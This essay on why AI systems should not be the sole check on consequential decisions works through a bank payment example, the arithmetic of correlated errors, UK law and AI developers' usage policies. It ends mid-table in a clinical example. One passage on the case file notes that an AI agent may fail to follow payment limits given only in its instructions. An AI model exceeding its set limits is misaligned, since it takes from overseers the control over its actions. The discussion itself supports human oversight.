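# Why AI systems should not be the sole check on fraud, compliance, medical, legal or security decisions

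## What it means for an AI to be the only check

A *check* is any step that can stop or change a decision before it takes effect. An AI system is the *sole check* when its output takes effect without a qualified person or separately controlled system having to agree first. If the AI makes a mistake, no other step can catch it before it affects someone. Organisations use AI to screen payments for fraud and customers for breaches of financial rules, read medical scans, draft legal documents and sort security alerts, and some let the output stand as the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, according to *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, a notice from SCL, a British society for technology law. People disagree about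 whether anyone should work this way when a mistake can harm someone's finances, health or livelihood, and about what counts as a check.

### One payment, four arrangements

At eleven on a Friday night, a bank customer tries to send £4,800 to her builder, whom she has never paid before. The payment is legitimate, but the bank's fraud model, which scores each payment by how closely it resembles past frauds, puts it well over the threshold. What happens next depends on how the bank uses the score.

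Suppose the AI blocks the payment. The payment fails as soon as the score comes back, and no employee hears about it. The block is an *adverse decision*, one that takes something from a person or refuses them something, such as denying a claim or closing an account. It is also a *false positive*, a legitimate case that is flagged. If a thief had been at her keyboard and the score had come out low, the bank would have had a *false negative*, a bad case that is let through. The AI is the only check against both errors. The bank is responsible for this arrangement as the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, as distinct from the developer that built it.

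A second check can be a fixed rule instead of a person. The bank could add a rule that stops its software from blocking any payment to a company on a register of verified traders, whatever the score. That would be a *controlled system*, a mechanism with fixed, tested rules that the AI cannot change. It is a check because it can stop a block before it takes effect, and a person is responsible for its content. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decisions, similarly treats a decision as human-made when a business settles in advance which payment cards it accepts and software applies the list. But fixed rules catch only what the people who wrote them foresaw, and each prevents only one kind of error. A daily limit of £5,000 would cap what a thief could take, but it would not help a customer whose honest payment the AI has blocked.

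A right of appeal is useful, but it is not a check, because it starts after the decision has taken effect. If an AI blocks a customer's payment to her builder, she can call on Monday and have someone review the case and release the money, but the builder has already gone unpaid. The ICO's draft describes a bank whose algorithm sets credit limits, with a human looking at a case only if the customer challenges the result, and classes this as lacking meaningful human involvement. A person has to come in before the decision applies, while it can still change. The draft also says that freezing an account on suspicion of fraud can be a significant enough decision to trigger legal safeguards. These come from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and Leiu (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making* that the Act's rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. They entitle the person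 to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act applies these safeguards to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so in British law the right of appeal is a remedy for decisions where the AI was the sole check. Appeals also correct only wrongly blocked payments, because a thief whose payment went through will not complain.

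Alternatively, the score might not block the payment by itself. The payment stays pending, and an analyst receives the AI's output as a *recommendation*, which has no effect until the *decision owner* acts on it. The decision owner is the person or body with the authority to decide, the information to do so, and the duty to answer for the result. If the analyst phones the customer, hears about the builder and releases the payment, she has made an *override*, a decision to depart from the AI's recommendation, and the AI was not the only check. If she instead approves the block along with forty others in ten minutes, the AI was the only check, even though the log shows her name.

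Two habits produce the second kind of analyst. *Automation bias* is following an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. *Automation complacency* is watching an automated system less closely because it is usually right. Even an alert analyst is no help if she lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome. Her review is then *nominal oversight*, which exists only on paper. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

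Second checks were sometimes a formality before AI was involved. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a hospital ethnography, describes children's wards where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. The observers found the second check "performative at best". One nurse reasoned that a dose that had been right on Wednesday was still right today. She may well have been correct, and such habits survive because the dose often is right.

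The 2025 Act has two tests for whether a decision is solely automated, and they would treat the hurried analyst differently. Under the general test, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Under the test for the intelligence services, a decision is not solely automated if the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence it. An analyst who approves everything unread has had that opportunity, so an intelligence agency that employed her would pass its test, while a bank that employed her would fail the general one. In the ICO's reading, occasional spot-checks would not be enough for the bank to pass, because some decisions would still go out unchecked.

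In the last arrangement, the AI assembles the file and a person decides. The software collects the customer's past payments, the payee's account history and the details of the device, and the analyst reaches a verdict without seeing a score. The AI is no longer a check on this payment, but it can still influence the verdict by leaving something out. *From Process to Evidence (2026)*, on legal AI, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation that a reader can look up, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent the tool missed. Nothing in the document shows that the precedent is missing, so a reader can find it only by redoing the work. Similarly, a file without the customer's earlier payments to builders looks as complete as a file with them. And if a model selected this payment for review, that model remains the sole check on every payment it did not select.

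### The arithmetic of a second check

A hypothetical example shows what a reviewer adds. Of 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent. The AI flags 90 of the frauds and 5% of the 9,900 sound payments, which is another 495. Only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct. Even a good model can produce this result, because sound payments outnumber frauds by 99 to one, so a small error rate on them creates far more false flags than correct ones.

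An added reviewer might judge every flag independently, clearing 80% of the false ones and wrongly clearing 10% of the true ones. By comparison, an equally skilled colleague might examine only one flag in ten and approve the rest unread.

| Illustrative figures | AI alone | Reviewer examines every flag | Reviewer examines one flag in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent customers left flagged | 495 | 99 | about 455 |
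| Frauds caught | 90 | 81 | about 89 |
| Share of standing flags that are right | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Frauds the AI never flagged | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If somebody actually examines a share *s* of the flags, 495 × (1 − 0.8*s*) innocent customers remain flagged. The careless reviewer repeats all of the AI's errors on the flags she does not open.

The diligent reviewer clears 396 innocent customers and lets nine frauds through. Overriding the AI helps only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI when they disagree, and she is right in 396 of 405 such cases. But a deployer that counts only the frauds caught will rate her careless colleague higher, because the colleague catches 89 and she catches 81. The colleague also spends less time. *PixSim (2026)*, a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes a median of six minutes per case. At that pace, reviewing all 585 flags takes about 58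 hours, while reviewing a tenth of them, as the colleague does, takes about six.

Real values for the reviewer's accuracy are hard to find, so *PixSim* assumes them and warns that every result about staffing depends on the assumption. Its analyst refuses 85% of fraudulent alerts when a thief has taken over the account, but 55% when a fraudster has talked the victim into paying, and wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate alerts. In the example, those rates leave about 15 innocent customers flagged instead of 99, and the frauds caught fall to about 77 if all are takeovers and 50 if all are persuasion scams. These rates change the exact trade-off between spared customers and escaped frauds, but not the direction of the argument.

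The label "false positive" can be unreliable. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse (2026)* describes a working detector of payment abuse that flagged 466 users, of whom investigators had confirmed 81 (about 17%) as fraudulent. A check of 20 unconfirmed accounts found that all 20 had been deactivated and had case notes consistent with payment fraud. A bank that treats every unconfirmed flag as an error may be counting its own delays in recording fraud as model errors.

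Neither reviewer changes the bottom row of the table, because the ten frauds that the AI passed are among 9,415 unflagged payments that nobody opens. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) includes the same limit in its simulation of American food-assistance payments, in which AI flags possible errors for staff to check before the benefits go out. The simulation assumes that the AI can catch a mistyped wage, because the payslip is in the file, but not income from a job the applicant never disclosed. Errors from undisclosed income go uncorrected however carefully staff check the flags.

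The remedy is to review some cases that the AI did not flag. In one version of Chohlas-Wood's simulation, staff who finish the flagged cases move on to unflagged ones, starting with those that a separate statistical model rates as riskiest. Card-fraud alert systems routinely send a random subset of transactions to manual review to find new patterns, according to *FAA Framework (2025)*. Random review is slow. If one in about 940 unflagged payments is fraudulent, a reviewer who makes no mistakes and spends six minutes on each would need about 94 hours per fraud found, compared with 39 minutes among flagged payments. Random review is mainly useful for estimating how much fraud the AI misses, which the bank cannot do by reviewing only flagged payments.

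When payments are very small, reviewing even the flagged ones costs too much. *Agentic Commerce Bench (2026)* covers software agents that spend money on their own, with a median payment of $0.007. If a human review costs $1.00, that is 143 times the median payment, so it makes sense for a person to review only an agent's accumulated record. The problem disappears once payments are measured in dollars, so it doesn't apply to a payment of £4,800.

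### When both checks make the same mistake

A second check helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first check's errors. The 80% in the example is the reviewer's success rate on legitimate payments that the AI wrongly flagged, and those payments are unusual. A large payment to a new payee late at night gets a high fraud score from a model and also looks odd to a person. If such cases mislead the reviewer so that she clears only 40% of the false flags, 297 innocent customers stay flagged instead of 99, even if she is as accurate as ever on everything else.

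Two parties' errors are independent when a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The chance that both are wrong is then the product of their error rates. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) works through a hypothetical audit of 1,000 diagnoses in which the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. The clinician is therefore wrong in a fifth of the cases the AI gets wrong, compared with fewer than a tenth of all cases. Overall accuracy doesn't show this overlap, because two models can each be right 90% of the time even if one fails on the same cases as the clinicians and the other catches what they miss. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count of shared errors for unaided clinicians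 and a fixed model on a hospital's own cases, so there is little evidence for claims that a particular pairing is safe.

In a 1986 experiment cited by Amoei and colleagues, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because some inputs are harder than others for every programmer.

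Errors that start out independent can also converge once one party sees the other's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. The researchers instructed the AI to analyse each case by itself before considering the clinician's answer, but it did not reliably do so. When the input already included the clinician's answer, the AI's output contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, against 3% when the AI answered first. The researchers devised this comparison after the trial, and it covers only 58 cases, but the gap is large. AI answers also influence people, through automation bias, which a later trial measured in physicians. Nurses who check each other's work face a similar problem. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues,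 2026) distinguishes independent verification from "primed" confirmation. It cites an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies of double-checking, one of which linked it to fewer medication errors.

A bank might hope to avoid human weaknesses by having a second AI check the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested that idea with a bank of ten AI judges, built from five models with two styles of prompt each, that had to pick the better of two responses. They express the value of *n* judges as an equivalent number of independent ones:

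n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten judges count as ten independent judges if ρ is zero, and as only one if ρ is one. The measured value was about 0.21, which makes ten judges equivalent to roughly 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than about five.

Better models still share errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reported the same pattern in an earlier generation. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time,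 compared with a third by chance, and more accurate models agreed more in their errors. Accuracy can still outweigh independence. On one of the two test sets that Hossain and colleagues used for the comparison, a majority vote of the three leading models beat every other combination, including a mixed group of eleven whose errors were much more independent. So a second model can be a useful check, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

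*The Specification as Quality Gate (2026)*, on AI review of AI-written computer code, adds that review needs both a different model and an outside reference, such as a written specification of what the code is meant to do. A controlled system has such a reference built in, since its rule does not come from the model. For the £4,800 payment, a telephone call to the customer would be a better check than a second model reading the same data, because she knows about the builder, who does not appear in the data.

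People who accept these points still disagree about what organisations should do. Some think a qualified person should be responsible for every consequential decision, with the AI gathering context and preparing a recommendation. Others think human review is mostly a formality that shifts blame. A third group would let AI decide alone within tested limits.

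## The case for a qualified owner of every consequential decision

Some arguments for giving every consequential decision a qualified owner weaken as AI becomes more accurate, but others have little to do with accuracy.

### Reasons that weaken as AI improves

The most familiar reason for having a qualified owner is that they will catch the AI's mistakes. How much this helps depends on how many mistakes the AI makes. In the earlier fraud example, only 15% of the AI's flags were correct, so a reviewer who cleared 80% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones was almost always right when she overrode the AI. Suppose the bank buys a better model whose flags are correct 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 flags, she would clear 40 of the 50 innocent customers but also release 95 of the 950 frauds. Most of her overrides would now be wrong, even though her skill hasn't changed. If *p* is the share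 of flags that are correct, her right and wrong overrides balance when 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.1*p*, which puts *p* at about 89%. Above that level, she makes the bank's decisions less accurate overall, although the bank might still want her if it considers blocking an honest customer much worse than missing a fraud.

A person can also look for facts that are not in the record. If the bank's data don't mention the builder, a more accurate model of the same data will have the same gap. Medicine has many such cases, because the right treatment depends partly on what the patient wants. The American Medical Association's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) makes doctors responsible for fitting each decision to the patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals" and for stepping in when technology fails an individual patient. The framework is based on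 the duties of the profession and includes no data on how often doctors' interventions help.

But an AI can ask questions too. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*. In it, Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and his co-authors argue that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including gathering information from patients. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios that people with chest pain would not want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He may well be right, but patients' preferences don't show who gathers facts better. The argument from missing facts is therefore strong against a model that only reads a file, but much weaker against one that can interview the customer. A bank could test whether its analysts learn more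 from these interviews than the AI does.

### Reasons that would survive a more accurate AI

A single faulty system can make the same mistake in thousands of cases. If a bank's fraud model misreads payments to builders, it will block all of them, whereas forty analysts are unlikely to share one misunderstanding. When many organisations use the same model, anyone it misjudges will be misjudged by all of them. Suppose three lenders each employ a loan officer who wrongly refuses 5% of sound applicants, and the officers' mistakes are independent. All three will refuse only one sound applicant in 8,000. If the lenders replace their officers with one shared model that wrongly refuses just 1%, each lender makes fewer mistakes, but the number of sound applicants refused by all three rises eightyfold, to one in 100.

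Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on one model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) focuses on the chance that all the decision-makers fail the same person, rather than on each model's error rate. Buying different models may not help much, because models often share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. Kim and colleagues found that models agree on errors more often when they share a developer or a base architecture.

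*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) looked for the same pattern among 3.4 million people who applied for jobs through pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics' models turned the results into "recommend" or "do not recommend". The company reused each person's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at several employers for most of a year. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of about 42% would have produced a figure of roughly 3%. Even among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any.

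These figures show that the outcomes were linked, but the rejections may still have been right, since someone who suits few jobs would also do badly with independent recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues partly addressed this by running 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. They also compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found no more applicants rejected everywhere than chance would predict. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had made the applications equally appealing, which gave employers little basis for agreeing on whom to reject.

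Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm need not shut out more people than several different ones would. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the employers share a ranking or each use their own. Under a shared ranking, a candidate who comes second at one firm may come first among those left for the next. They accept that the result changes if each firm takes everyone above a fixed score, because different algorithms then give a candidate more chances to pass. Fraud checks are closer to the second case, since a bank has no fixed number of payments to let through. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

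The argument from repeated errors supports variety in judgement, and human owners are only one way to get it. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the hiring study, prefers to have firms randomise some of their decisions. An owner adds variety only if she forms her own view of each case. She can also help correct the cause of repeated errors, which randomising can't do. An analyst who has released ten legitimate payments to a builder in a week can report the pattern and, if she has the authority, have the bank change the model.

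The person affected also has a claim to reasons, and to a hearing from someone who can reconsider. The American Medical Association opposes replacing physician review with AI when health insurers decide what to cover, according to its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind each adverse decision. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a knee scan because it believes the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy, when she has and paid for it herself. If she knows the reason, she can send the receipts. This benefit shrinks as the insurer's AI makes fewer mistakes, but a patient who was correctly refused still needs the reason so that she can plan around it or argue that the guideline is bad. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), which draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, contrasts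 algorithmic decisions with practices in which people exchange arguments as equals and sometimes bring about something new. A patient who persuades a doctor that the guideline should change has taken part in such a practice.

However, software can show which rule it applied, and an appeal can provide the hearing. The claim to reasons therefore requires a person to be involved before the decision only when an appeal would come too late, as it would for a patient whose condition worsens while she waits.

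Finally, society can hold a person to account in ways that don't work on an AI model. A doctor who approves a harmful decision can lose her licence, her job or a lawsuit, and she knows this when she decides. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March proposed model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". By contrast, Axios reports that the Food and Drug Administration is considering, in a discussion paper, assessing generative AI medical devices in much the same way as physicians. A regulator could test an AI model and withdraw it from use, but the model would have no career at stake when it made a decision.

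A court can make a hospital or insurer pay for a mistake even when no individual owned the decision. The case for an individual owner therefore also depends on the premise that the threat of a personal penalty makes her more careful than a penalty on her employer would. A more accurate AI would not weaken that premise, though it could be false for other reasons.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

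Two leading AI developers have written versions of this view into their terms of use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, effective from 12 November 2026, covers recommendations about individuals in eleven areas: legal matters, medicine, personal investment and tax advice, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and the adjudication of disputes or immigration status. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review".

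| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What needs review | Recommendations about individuals in eleven listed areas | Steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests, with twelve areas as examples |
| Who reviews | Someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | A human, or a licensed professional where tailored advice requires a licence |
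| When | Before the advice reaches the person or the decision takes effect | Not specified |
| Reviewer's power | Authority to change the output | Not specified |
| Telling the person that AI was used | Required | Not part of this rule |
| Favourable decisions | Some exempt from review | No exemption |

Anthropic's rule comes close to requiring a decision owner, because the reviewer must understand the field and be able to change the result, and "remains responsible" for it. OpenAI's rule is less strict about the reviewer but covers more kinds of action. It applies to "transactions" and "submissions" as well as decisions, and names financial activities as a sensitive area, so a bank that let an OpenAI model block the £4,800 payment without review would probably break it. Anthropic's list doesn't clearly cover that payment, because its finance entry concerns investments and taxes, and its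 credit entry concerns loans and credit lines.

AI companies have changed the wording of their usage policies as AI systems have begun to act as well as advise. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions", but the new text says "actions" instead. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of its changes as clarifications, but the high-risk rules now cover more uses. In the previous update, they applied only to outputs that consumers would see. They now also apply to an employer that uses the model internally to rank job candidates.

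OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions to certain restrictions. Anthropic's review requirement excludes internal research, drafting and summaries that are not the final recommendation, as well as fixed rules that the model applies without judging the individual. An AI that only assembles a case file would therefore not need review, even though an omission from that file can change the decision. In law enforcement and criminal justice, however, Anthropic prohibits customers from using its models even to suggest decisions, so a qualified reviewer would not make that use acceptable.

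Anthropic also treats favourable and adverse decisions differently. Where the law allows, a deployer may act without human review when the AI recommends paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, or granting or continuing a public benefit. The decision must be wholly favourable to the individual. If a claimant asks for £3,000 and the AI recommends paying £2,000, a qualified person must review the recommendation because it denies the claimant £1,000. An approval with conditions also needs review because it is not wholly favourable.

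This saves a lot of work when most recommendations are favourable. If an AI recommends full payment for 800 of 1,000 claims, staff can spend their time on the other 200, where a mistake would hurt a claimant. Loans are not on the list of exemptions, and a loan that someone can't repay may harm them even though they asked for it.

The drawback is that the AI becomes the sole check on the 800 approvals. A wrongly paid claim doesn't harm the claimant, but the insurer loses money, other policyholders may pay more, and a dishonest claimant who learns what the AI approves can repeat the fraud. The exemption would work badly for bank payments, because releasing the £4,800 is favourable to the customer only if she requested it. If a thief made the request, the release empties her account.

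Developers have an interest in requiring a qualified person to review a model's output. If the model gives bad advice and a customer's employee approves it, the developer can point to someone who agreed to be responsible. An older version of Anthropic's policy made the customer's business responsible for accuracy, and the current version names the qualified person instead of the developer. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because mandatory review also makes the product more expensive to use, which hurts the developer. But the rules are not evidence that review catches errors.

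They are also hard to enforce. Anthropic can warn, restrict or cut off a customer who breaks its policy, but it can't easily see what a reviewer does after the model produces its output. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Marks & Clerk, welcomes the policy as self-regulation but asks whether contract terms are enough without government enforcement. A patient whose insurer ignores the review requirement has no contract with the developer to rely on.

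The American Medical Association also has an interest, since its members' work is at stake, though in its framework it allows tasks to move to technology, other staff and patients. It asks physicians to help decide which responsibilities should remain theirs. It also asks the profession to preserve clinical expertise that is independent of AI, which physicians need if they are to remain qualified owners of decisions. The *JAMA* piece also warns that AI is eroding doctors' skills.

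### A case file for the payment to the builder

A fictional case file makes the division of labour easier to judge. Suppose the bank holds the £4,800 payment and an AI agent, a system that can search records and use software by itself, prepares the following file for an analyst.

| Part of the file | What the agent enters |
|---|---|
| Facts, each with its source | £4,800 requested at 23:02 on Friday from the customer's usual phone (payment log). First payment to this payee (account history). Payee's name matches the account (reply from the payee's bank). |
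| Evidence of fraud | New payee, late hour, largest payment in two years. |
| Evidence of an honest payment | Usual phone, no recent password change, three purchases from a builders' merchant since March. |
| What is missing | No invoice. Nobody has spoken to the customer. Searches covered two years of payments from this account and none of her accounts elsewhere. |
| Recommendation, on a separate page | Keep holding the payment until an analyst has called the customer. Release it if she confirms the payee and the amount. |

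The sources let the analyst check the agent's copy against the original record. A separate entry for innocent explanations makes the agent search for them, which matters because the fraud model selected this payment for its suspicious features. The entry for missing information only partly addresses omissions, since an agent can't list a record it doesn't know exists. The bank should therefore decide in advance which searches every file needs, and its software should show which of them the agent ran.

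The recommendation goes on a separate page so that the analyst can write down her own provisional view first. Otherwise she may read the evidence as support for a conclusion she has already seen. The fraud score belongs on that page too, because she could infer the recommendation from a score of 97 out of 100.

The analyst then looks for information missing from the file. She calls the customer on a number the bank already held, since a thief who has taken over the account may have supplied a new one. She asks what the payment is for before mentioning a builder, so the customer has to explain it herself. The agent recommended releasing the money if the customer confirmed the payee and the amount, but a customer whom a fraudster had talked into paying would confirm both. So the analyst also asks how the customer found the builder, whether the work has started, and whether anyone has told her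 to hurry or to hide something from the bank. If the answers make sense, the analyst releases the payment. If she refuses it, she tells the customer why and what evidence would change the decision.

Some limits should not depend on either the agent or the analyst. The bank can let the agent read records and write to the file, but give it no means of releasing or refusing a payment. Its software can accept a verdict only with the analyst's own login and a written reason, and can require a second person's approval above a set amount. It can also pass a held payment to a duty manager after two hours, so that a delay doesn't become a refusal nobody chose. Anthropic similarly requires that when its models operate machinery, the equipment or a controller independent of the model must enforce limits such as those on speed, force and dose. A payment limit that exists only in the agent's instructions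 is weaker, because the agent may fail to follow them.

These controls can guarantee that an analyst logged in and typed a reason, but not that she read the file first. Critics of human review expect that she often won't.

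## The case that human review is a false safeguard

Critics of human review argue that people can't reliably do what oversight rules require, and that the rules make matters worse by implying that they can. When an analyst approves a file without reading it, these critics mostly blame her job rather than her carelessness.

### The work that automation leaves to people

The argument is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants that ran themselves until something went wrong. Designers often saw human operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them, but left them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it failed.

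People are bad at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can copy down a reading without taking it in. Taking over from the automated system is hard too, since skills fade without practice and an emergency calls for more skill than usual.

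Bainbridge also described a problem that practice wouldn't solve. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then gives the operator what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", judging whether those decisions are good. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and faster, she can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. When she disagrees with it, nobody knows whose answer to prefer.

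Not all of this applies to a bank. A fraud analyst can hold a payment while she thinks, and in the earlier example 85% of the flags she reviewed were false, so she had plenty of errors to find. But errors become rarer as the model improves. At six minutes per case, she reviews ten flags an hour. If 95% of them are correct, she sees a wrong one about every two hours, and if 99.5% are correct, about every 20 hours, or twice in a working week. Her job is then much more like the operator's, though it would take experiments to show how many of those errors she would catch.

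Bainbridge suggested that plants keep their operators and let them control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where an operator must check individual decisions, she wanted the computer to use methods and a pace that the operator could follow, even if that made it less efficient. A bank could similarly keep its analysts in practice by having them decide some cases without the AI. This is expensive, and Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

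### How weak review can do harm

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a review that catches few errors can leave people worse off than no review. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they require oversight that people cannot provide. As a result, the policies give agencies a false sense of security and make faulty algorithms look acceptable.

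Suppose a benefits agency's staff wrongly refuse 4% of sound claims, and a vendor offers an AI tool that wrongly refuses 6%. The agency would reject the tool if it had to work alone. The vendor proposes that staff review each refusal, and everyone assumes they will catch half of the mistakes, which would cut the error rate to 3%. The agency buys the tool, but the reviewers catch only one mistake in ten, so the error rate is 5.4%, higher than it was before.

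| Illustrative figures | Sound claims wrongly refused, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Staff without the tool | 400 |
| Tool without review | 600 |
| Tool with review, as the agency expected | 300 |
| Tool with review, in practice | 540 |

The review spares 60 people, but the promise of review led the agency to adopt a tool that wrongly refuses 140 more people than its staff did.

Green also argues that human oversight lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. In one of his examples, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to an image from a shop's security camera. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives should have done more before arresting anyone, but blaming them draws attention away from the decision to use the software.

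Green's claim that oversight policies help faulty systems get adopted is harder to prove than his claim that reviewers miss errors, because it requires knowing what an agency would have done if it couldn't promise a review. Some agencies would have bought the tool anyway, and for the people they serve, even a weak review is a small improvement over none.

Reviewers' working conditions make the problem worse. Green told the *Financial Times* that people who oversee algorithms have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). The example was Gmail, where someone can lose their account because of a wrong decision.

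### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so the aircraft switched to a mode in which the pilots had control and the computer no longer prevented a stall. An aircraft stalls when it flies too slowly with its nose too high, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover. One of the junior pilots pulled it up instead. The other tried to correct him, but the design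 of the controls kept each from feeling what the other was doing.

The warnings then became misleading. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

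French investigators blamed a combination of factors, including the aircraft's feedback to the pilots and the pilots' training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. A typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors. Airbus had not yet replaced them on this aircraft.

Elish accepts that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover, but she criticizes the rules for dividing responsibility. Under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Federal regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. A confusing handover therefore doesn't count as a fault in the autopilot, and any crash that follows looks like pilot error.

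A bank can create the same arrangement without intending to. When a customer complains about one of the forty blocks an analyst approved in ten minutes, the bank can trace the mistake to the analyst more easily than to the model, which worked as designed, or to the manager who set her workload.

Moral crumple zones don't form after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The machine had indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so the technician could learn of an overdose only from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had also found the manufacturer at fault. A reviewer who had the case file in front of her is easier to blame than that technician, because people can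 say that she should have noticed the error. However, Elish writes about public blame, and a court may divide responsibility differently.

Blaming the last person to act also makes the cause harder to fix. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI and argues that a system can cause an accident even when every part works as specified. For example, a fraud model may meet its accuracy target and an analyst may meet her target of forty cases every ten minutes, but the bank still blocks legitimate payments because nobody has time to phone the customers. Replacing the analyst would not fix this, because the new analyst would have no more time to call.

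### Why a doctor might approve a result she thinks is wrong

Most of these arguments assume that the reviewer misses the error. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes an example in which the reviewer suspects one. A doctor sees a lump on an ultrasound of a patient's thyroid gland and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the AI's result, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable.

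Extra work and liability can change a doctor's decision, as in this made-up example. Suppose a needless biopsy does the patient 1 unit of harm and a delayed cancer diagnosis does 20. If the doctor overrides the AI, she bears 0.2 units of extra work, plus 20 units of liability if the patient has cancer. She puts the chance of cancer at 3%.

| Expected cost | Accept the flag and do a biopsy | Override the flag |
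|---|---|---|
| Harm to the patient | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Extra work for the doctor | 0 | 0.20 |
| Liability for the doctor | 0 | 0.60 |
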